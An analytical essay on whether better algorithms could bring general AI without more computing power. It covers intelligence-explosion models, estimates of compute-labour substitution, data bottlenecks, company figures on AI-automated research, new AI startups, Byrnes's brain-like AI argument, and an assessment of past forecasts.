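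Those figures mostly leave out better post-training and entirely new abilities. After allowing for both, Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew throughout the period they studied but would be fixed in their scenario. Each doubling would take twice as long as the last if r were 0.5, and about 30% less time than the last if r were 2.

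Tom Davidson, one of the two, later wrote *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* with Thomas Houlden. Their central value for r was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

The time needed to train each new model could also slow the loop. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, the developer could cut training from two months to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model.

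### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Lowering r to allow for fixed hardware was a rough correction. How much to lower it depends on how well millions of AI researchers could use a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. They might catch mistakes before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully, stop each one as soon as the answer is clear, and learn more from the result. They could also work on harnesses and prompts, which take little compute to test. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large experiment, adding researchers may not speed up progress much.

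Economists describe the two possibilities with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use

research effort = [γKˢ + (1 − γ)Lˢ]^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ,

where K is computing power for research, L is labour by people or AI systems, and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The next table holds K at 1, gives both inputs equal weight, and adds researchers.

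| Labour (L) | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double the original research effort, but if σ is 2, effort keeps growing as researchers join. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, an explosion happens whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

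To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If compute can easily replace labour, a company should buy much more compute per employee as its price falls. From 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then changed one assumption, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the latest models, which keep growing. In this second version, K was the number of such experiments a company could afford. The price of a FLOP had fallen, but the price of one of these experiments had risen faster than wages. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

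The second version also counters one argument for an explosion. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so that researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. But if researchers always need to test ideas on models as powerful as the best available, better algorithms don't help, because they also make the best models more powerful, and a useful experiment needs as much computing power as before.

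Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu took a figure for how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. A wrong but constant ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, since the method relies on changes over time. If the ratio varied, both could be wrong, particularly the second, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company had enough compute to run never changed. The first estimate has better data behind it, but if its formula were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have completely changed the answer.

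Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe those findings as inconclusive. They propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. As a cheaper option, managers could estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Limits from scale and data

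If past algorithms worked partly because training runs kept growing, r would be lower on fixed hardware even with plenty of experiments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve r and could "very plausibly" block an explosion. For example, if r fell from 1.2 to 0.6, each doubling would take 59% more time than the last instead of 11% less. However, Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 for r already allows for some of this effect, so halving both ends of that range would count part of it twice.

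Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. In its notes, Forethought imagines a separate pool of algorithms for each scale of training, which researchers can explore only once they have enough compute. The pool at a larger scale may be much richer than earlier ones, in which case forecasts based on past rates of progress would be too pessimistic. This supports the fixed-compute claim only if researchers can already explore the rich pool at today's scale.

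Forethought is more confident that a shortage of data wouldn't stop the loop. It expects AI systems that are very good at AI research to invent a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does. Such an algorithm could learn other jobs from a realistic amount of experience. The learning algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained to play chess can't play Go, so an algorithm developed on computer-based tasks might also work on very different ones. If so, developers could get child-like learning without working out how children learn.

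But the AI systems doing this research would probably be inefficient learners themselves. Today's models understand the transformer because they were trained on a huge number of articles, discussions and programs about it. There would be no such literature on a technique an AI system had just invented, so the next model might use it poorly. Developers could generate examples for the model to learn from, at a cost. Data quality would also become harder to improve once models passed the best human experts, because companies could no longer get better examples by paying people to write them.

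Forethought argues that these delays would slow the loop but not stop it from accelerating. If three successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months, making each 50% longer gives 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, so each step is still shorter than the last. This depends on the percentage delay staying roughly constant. If each new technique were further than the last from anything people had written about, and so harder for models to learn, the steps could get longer.

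The same shortage could delay the start of the loop. Companies have plenty of data on programming but much less on how good researchers choose what to try. If models generalise poorly from one research task to another, developers may have to collect examples of most AI research tasks before AI can do all of them.

### How much AI research does AI do now?

Companies report that the amount of research they give to AI systems is growing rapidly. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, on average, according to company figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of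 its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how far AI has automated its whole research programme. Tadepalli describes how it divided its work on developing models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. But Anthropic published only overall shares, not the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders can't check individual ratings.

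The companies' figures are a more direct measure of how much work AI systems do than of how much they speed up discovery. A team can merge eight times as much code without finding better algorithms any faster. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

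Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to check whether the loop might already sustain itself. They assumed a return to research of 1, meaning that each tripling of algorithmic efficiency takes three times as much research effort as the last. Their other estimates imply that each tripling raises a model's ECI score by about 7 points. The loop would sustain itself only if those points made research about three times as productive, so they calculate that each point would have to add roughly 15% to research effort.

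Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by an average of 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of seven points would then less than double productivity, and progress would slow down without more people or hardware. The true gain per point may be lower, because research also needs experiments and the fourfold estimate covers only the work of staff. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each extra point has been increasing. They don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

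METR has tested more directly whether AI agents can improve algorithms. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors had already made the training faster, at a labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The results come from one run, so they are weak evidence about agents in general, but they fit the idea that agents quickly use up the easy discoveries.

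AI systems may also be best at improvements with limited potential gains, such as getting a program to use more of a chip's capacity. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at easily checked work like this while remaining worse at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. Child-like learning would be such a breakthrough. They add that a system optimizing only for test scores might still discover a breakthrough algorithm.

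Simpler models of AI research treat quantity as a replacement for quality, so enough first-year students could outperform the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover a growing number of tasks.

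Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with the latter ranging from 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of one. The model also leaves out limits on compute for experiments, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree.

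The current pace of progress may be a poor guide to whether AI self-improvement has begun to amplify itself. According to the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a self-improvement loop can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without such a loop.

### If the loop doesn't sustain itself

People can search for the missing algorithms too, so the fixed-compute claim doesn't require an explosion. But recent progress has depended on rapidly growing staff and hardware. If r is 1, and both research effort and algorithmic efficiency have tripled every year, then all the research ever done would amount to only about 11 months of work at the current pace.

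If staff and hardware stopped growing, the next doubling of efficiency would therefore take 11 months, the one after that 22 months, and the third more than three and a half years. A 20-fold gain, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's to reach Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor, would take about 17 years without that growth, but less than three if research effort kept tripling.

Companies could also freeze their hardware and keep hiring researchers. If extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, efficiency could keep rising at close to its recent rate. If they can't, most of the new staff would spend their time waiting to use the same chips.

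## How soon could the missing algorithms arrive?

Some researchers expect general AI within a few years because they think existing methods will reach it. Others are sure that existing methods will fail, but expect better ones to take decades. Only people who think new algorithms are both necessary and near support the claim that better algorithms could bring general AI soon, and many of them are also counting on more hardware.

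### Necessary, near, or both?

LeCun told an audience in Paris on 16 September 2026 that large language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He nevertheless expects general AI in "several years", according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?* by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation concerned about AI risk.

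Transformer quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that existing techniques might reach general AI "with some innovation", and that there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. In June 2026 he said general AI was only a few years away. He gave that timeline without knowing whether any big ideas are missing, so it is weak evidence of how hard they would be to find.

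In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that researchers would find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that scaling has failed. But in the remark Marcus quotes, Altman did not say that general AI was impossible without such an architecture. By July, Altman was saying that we were already "in the singularity".

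Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if its exponential improvement continued. That improvement has come from larger budgets and more chips as well as better algorithms, so his forecast doesn't support the claim that better algorithms could bring general AI soon without more computing power.

LeCun's case for a new kind of AI depends partly on whether language models can learn how the world works from text alone, and experiments have given mixed results. In a 2022 experiment described in Transformer, researchers trained an early version of GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later study, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York City almost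 perfectly, but their internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. A model can therefore learn a good picture of its world by predicting sequences, but it can also make accurate predictions without learning one.

### Companies betting on new methods

Investors are funding a broad search for new algorithms. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 "neolabs", independent AI companies founded by researchers within a two-year period. Together they had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code. Amodei has projected that training a single model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute would cost about $10 billion, so the neolabs' combined funding would pay for only two such runs.

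The table lists some of the companies that hope to change how AI learns or reasons. Most details come from Transformer's July 2026 survey, updated with later news where available.

| Company | Main idea | Reported funding | Progress made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | World models that predict abstract summaries | Over $1 billion | No product plans or timetable |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Learning by trial and error, without human data | Over $1 billion | No product |
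| Safe Superintelligence, or SSI (Ilya Sutskever) | Undisclosed | About $8 billion | Almost none |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | Models of three-dimensional space | $1 billion in 2026 | Marble, which creates environments to explore |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from far less data | $180 million | Research stage |
| Core Automation (Jerry Tworek) | Continual learning from less data | Sought $500 million to $1 billion | Launched in April 2026 |
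| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | Language models combined with explicit symbols | $13.5 million | A design for a 3D-printed material |

Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation come closest to child-like learning. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, Flapping Airplanes estimates that people need 100,000 to a million times less data than current models. The company is considering new ways to measure error during training and may replace gradient descent, which trains nearly all deep learning models by making small adjustments to their parameters.

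Jerry Tworek led OpenAI's work on the reasoning models o1 and o3, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026). He left in January 2026 because he found it hard to do more fundamental research there. His new company, Core Automation, wants to build models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data. That would be a remarkable advance, but people would still be 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient if Flapping Airplanes is right about the size of the gap. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company is also looking for architectures that scale better than transformers. Such an architecture would be most useful to a developer with a lot of hardware.

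World models may need scaling too. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". To improve as much as language models did between GPT-2 and GPT-3, they will need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks. Start-ups already pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

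AMI Labs is still at the research and building stage, its co-founder Michael Rabbat said, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* (September 2026). MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, has published more. In November 2026 it released PAN 2, a world model that takes a starting scene and a written description of an action, then produces a video of what might happen. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports advanced results on tests of physical consistency and cause and effect. Other researchers can check those results because the university also released the model's parameters and code. But predicting physical events is only a small part of the cognitive work that people do.

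Sutskever's company, SSI, has the most money and has revealed the least. In July 2026 Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI and promised it access to the Vera Rubin computing platform, which fits Sutskever's expectation that the new age of research would have "big computers". Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* argues that Nvidia wouldn't have invested so much unless it was reasonably sure the work would produce results. That is possible, but Nvidia also benefits when more companies use its chips. A month after the investment, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI might soon show its first product.

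A new method also has to do something that language models can't. Unreasonable Labs says its system designed a strong, flexible and lightweight sheet based on the structure of a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar design, which looked passable to them, though they aren't engineers. Scientists had published papers on materials inspired by butterfly wings for decades, so the idea may have been in the training data.

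### Byrnes's case for a sudden breakthrough

Byrnes doubts that language models will ever found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. In 2025 he argued that a different, brain-like kind of AI eventually would. He thinks this kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years or less. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

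Byrnes's argument starts with the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do. If one of these theories were complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that learned languages and did science. The existing simulations have no practical use, so Byrnes concludes that a very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

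He expects progress to look sudden because of how such a system would learn. A language model acquires many human abilities by imitating human text, so it becomes useful long before it can do everything a person can. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from scratch, the way DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Until it understood a great deal, language models could do everything it could for less money, and few people would pay attention to it.

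Byrnes argues that by the time an AI built on the missing algorithms became useful, its developers would already have solved most of the hard problems. Anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would probably also have stopped it from using language or doing original intellectual work. He guesses that the remaining research would take between 0 and 30 person-years. Developers could then make the system larger, run it faster and copy it.

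He also expects training to take less than a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4's training run used 25,000 times as much. If he is right, the fixed-compute claim is true by a wide margin, but his figure depends on a low estimate of how much computation a brain does.

Byrnes's forecast gives less support to "soon". He says the new kind of AI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, between 2030 and 2050, but doesn't rule out a longer wait. He also concedes that people rarely make sudden breakthroughs in highly profitable technology that they could have made years earlier. He lists wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin among the exceptions.

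### What his critics say

One reader pointed out that the success of language models is the main reason people expect general AI soon. If language models can't lead to it, it isn't clear why a better method would appear within ten years. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time and still haven't found its algorithm.

Another reader replied that cheap computing power has changed the situation. In 2025, a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps about as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime, cost around $200,000. The reader expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years, which would let many teams test ideas at that size. But on those grounds alone, the reader would put the chance of general AI within ten years at no more than about 25%. If the probability is spread evenly over Byrnes's 20-year range, a quarter of it also falls before 2035.

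AI researchers might also find the algorithm before neuroscientists do. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto described a way of learning from differences between successive predictions of reward. Researchers realised only years later that the brain's dopamine system works in much the same way.

Other readers doubted that the cortex uses a fundamentally better algorithm. If it already learns much as transformers do, language models may instead lack something that other parts of the brain provide, which developers could add. Several newer network designs perform only about as well as the transformer, and one reader took this as a sign that most gains come from scaling. Another replied that these designs might share a limit because they all take the same general approach.

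A reader who had spent years in a lab that modelled the cortex expected brain-like systems to work badly for a long time before they worked well. Byrnes agreed, but said that researchers had already been in that stage for decades. His answer is consistent, but it makes his theory hard to test, because he would expect disappointing results until the breakthrough.

Recent progress in mathematics weakens one part of Byrnes's argument. He wrote that imitating people naturally limits language models to existing human knowledge. One reader objected that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers might take them past that limit, and this now seems to be happening. Epoch AI has a collection of 50 unsolved research problems in mathematics, and 80,000 Hours reports that it listed six as solved by AI in September 2026. Byrnes could still be right about work such as running a company,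 where a computer can't easily check whether a decision was good.

### How have earlier forecasts fared?

In the late 1950s the New York Times described Rosenblatt's perceptron as the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Networks descended from it can now talk, see and write, but that took more than fifty years. Turing's child machine, the oldest proposal for developmental learning, still doesn't exist after 76 years.

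In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, projected the growth of hardware, and predicted general AI around 2028. Cannell used a similar method in 2022 and gave a roughly 75% chance of general AI by 2032. His forecast relies more on hardware than on algorithms. He thought algorithms rarely held the field back, because researchers have plenty of ideas but need a lot of computing power to test them.

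Cannell's hardware premise has come true, since by 2023 training runs had used more computation than he estimated for a human lifetime. General AI did not follow immediately, but he expected human-level systems between 2026 and 2032, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. If his 75% probability is spread evenly over those seven years, a first year without general AI should lower it only to 72%.

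A LessWrong commenter's forecast fits the claim about algorithms much better. The commenter expected that a model at about the level of GPT-5 or GPT-6 could automate the search for better algorithms. The search would then take no more than a year, and its results would make AI much more capable without extra hardware or data, all within two to three years. The commenter wrote about GPT-5 as a future model, so the comment must predate GPT-5's release in August 2025, and the forecast expires by August 2028.

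More than a year has passed since GPT-5 came out, and nobody has announced a breakthrough of that kind. If the search needed a model like GPT-6 Astra instead, the deadline is about September 2027. Even then, the forecast will be hard to grade. AI has become much more capable since GPT-5, but outsiders can't tell whether the gains came at constant compute because they don't know how much compute was used to train the newest models. One reader agreed with the commenter that present algorithms are inefficient but thought the schedule was too fast.

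Sceptics have made bad predictions too. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months GPT-3.5 could often answer a question about this correctly, and GPT-4 could do so easily. Even optimists have underestimated progress on tests. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours article's author forecast that AI would score 32% on a set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had nearly perfect scores by September 2026.

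These cases suggest that people often underestimate how long it will take to build human-like minds, but expect high test scores later than they come. Developers who know what a test contains can train a model for it, but nobody can do the same for everything a person might have to learn.

The next table shows the dated forecasts that are still open.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Main assumption |
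|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | General AI around 2028 | Hardware matches the brain |
| Cannell | 2022 | 75% chance of general AI by 2032 | Training compute matches a human lifetime |
| LessWrong commenter | Before August 2025 | Major algorithmic breakthroughs in two to three years | AI automates the search |
| Amodei | January 2025 | "Powerful capabilities" in two to three years | Rapid progress continues |
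| Byrnes | 2025 | A new kind of AI in 5 to 25 years | People discover a brain-like algorithm |
| 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | Over 50% chance of general AI by 2035 | Compute and algorithms keep improving for several years |

Only the LessWrong commenter and Byrnes expect better algorithms to produce the decisive gain without more computing power. Byrnes's range doesn't begin until 2030.

### How often do large advances come?

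Another way to estimate the wait is to ask how often researchers have made advances as important as the transformer. Suppose such advances come at random, on average once every ten years. The average number in five years is then 0.5. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random events of this kind, gives

chance of none = e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61
chance of exactly one = 0.5 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.30.

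The chance of at least one advance is therefore 39%, and the chance of at least two is 9%. The table shows how the five-year chances change with the average rate and the number of advances required.

| Average rate | At least one | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 22% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Once in 10 years | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| Once in 5 years | 63% | 26% | 8% |

Nobody knows which row is right. LSTMs date from 1997 and transformers from 2017, which suggests one advance in 20 years, but counting AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning training in 2024 gives about one every five years. Even if everyone agreed on exactly one advance in the past decade, a single event is too little to estimate the rate well. The usual 90% confidence interval would run from about one in 200 years to one every two years, which puts the chance of another within five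 years anywhere from 3% to 91%.

The rate of discovery may also be changing. More researchers are looking for new methods than ever, with more money and cheaper experiments. But they may already have found the easiest ideas, and each new one has to beat transformers that thousands of people have spent years improving.

The number of missing advances is just as unclear. Hassabis thinks it may be none, one or two. If sample efficiency, continual learning and long-term planning each need a separate breakthrough, the last column applies, and the chance of getting all three within five years is small at any of these rates. But one new learning algorithm might solve all three problems, as Byrnes expects.

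An advance as large as the transformer also might not be the kind that general AI requires. If only a third of such advances were the right kind, the chance of getting one of that kind within five years would fall from 39% to 15%.

Developers would then need time to turn the idea into a working system. GPT-4 came out six years after the transformer. If the missing algorithm takes that long to develop, general AI can arrive within five years only if someone has already invented the algorithm. Someone may already have done so, since many of the ideas behind deep learning date from the 1970s and 1980s, long before most researchers took them seriously. Byrnes expects a much shorter delay because the algorithm he has in mind would not need huge data centres or a large new workforce.

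### Scaling may get there first

A new method also has to compete with language models that keep improving. 80,000 Hours expects the main sources of their progress to continue until at least 2028. It estimates that each year training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows twelvefold. At that rate, developers could train a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by about 2028, the same increase as between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

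If training runs had stayed at GPT-4's size and algorithms had become three times as efficient every year, the same increase would have taken about eleven and a half years, until about 2034. Even that estimate assumes algorithms would improve as quickly without larger training runs.

Scaling still seems to work. Anthropic's Mythos model did much better than the trend on a combination of tests, and 80,000 Hours considers a larger pre-training run the leading explanation. But reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, so developers can no longer get easy growth by expanding it much faster than their total compute budget.

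According to 80,000 Hours, investment and the number of researchers can't keep growing at their current rates much beyond 2030. It expects AI either to reach roughly human level by then or to start improving much more slowly. If scaling produces general AI before 2030, new algorithms of the kind LeCun and Byrnes want won't have been necessary. Otherwise, the date of general AI will depend much more on when researchers find them.

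Marblestone told Transformer that scaling might not solve continual learning directly but could produce an AI researcher that does. He doubts this will happen soon, because he expects language models to have trouble thinking beyond the methods that produced them. An algorithm discovered this way might run on very little hardware, even though discovering it had required the largest computers ever built.
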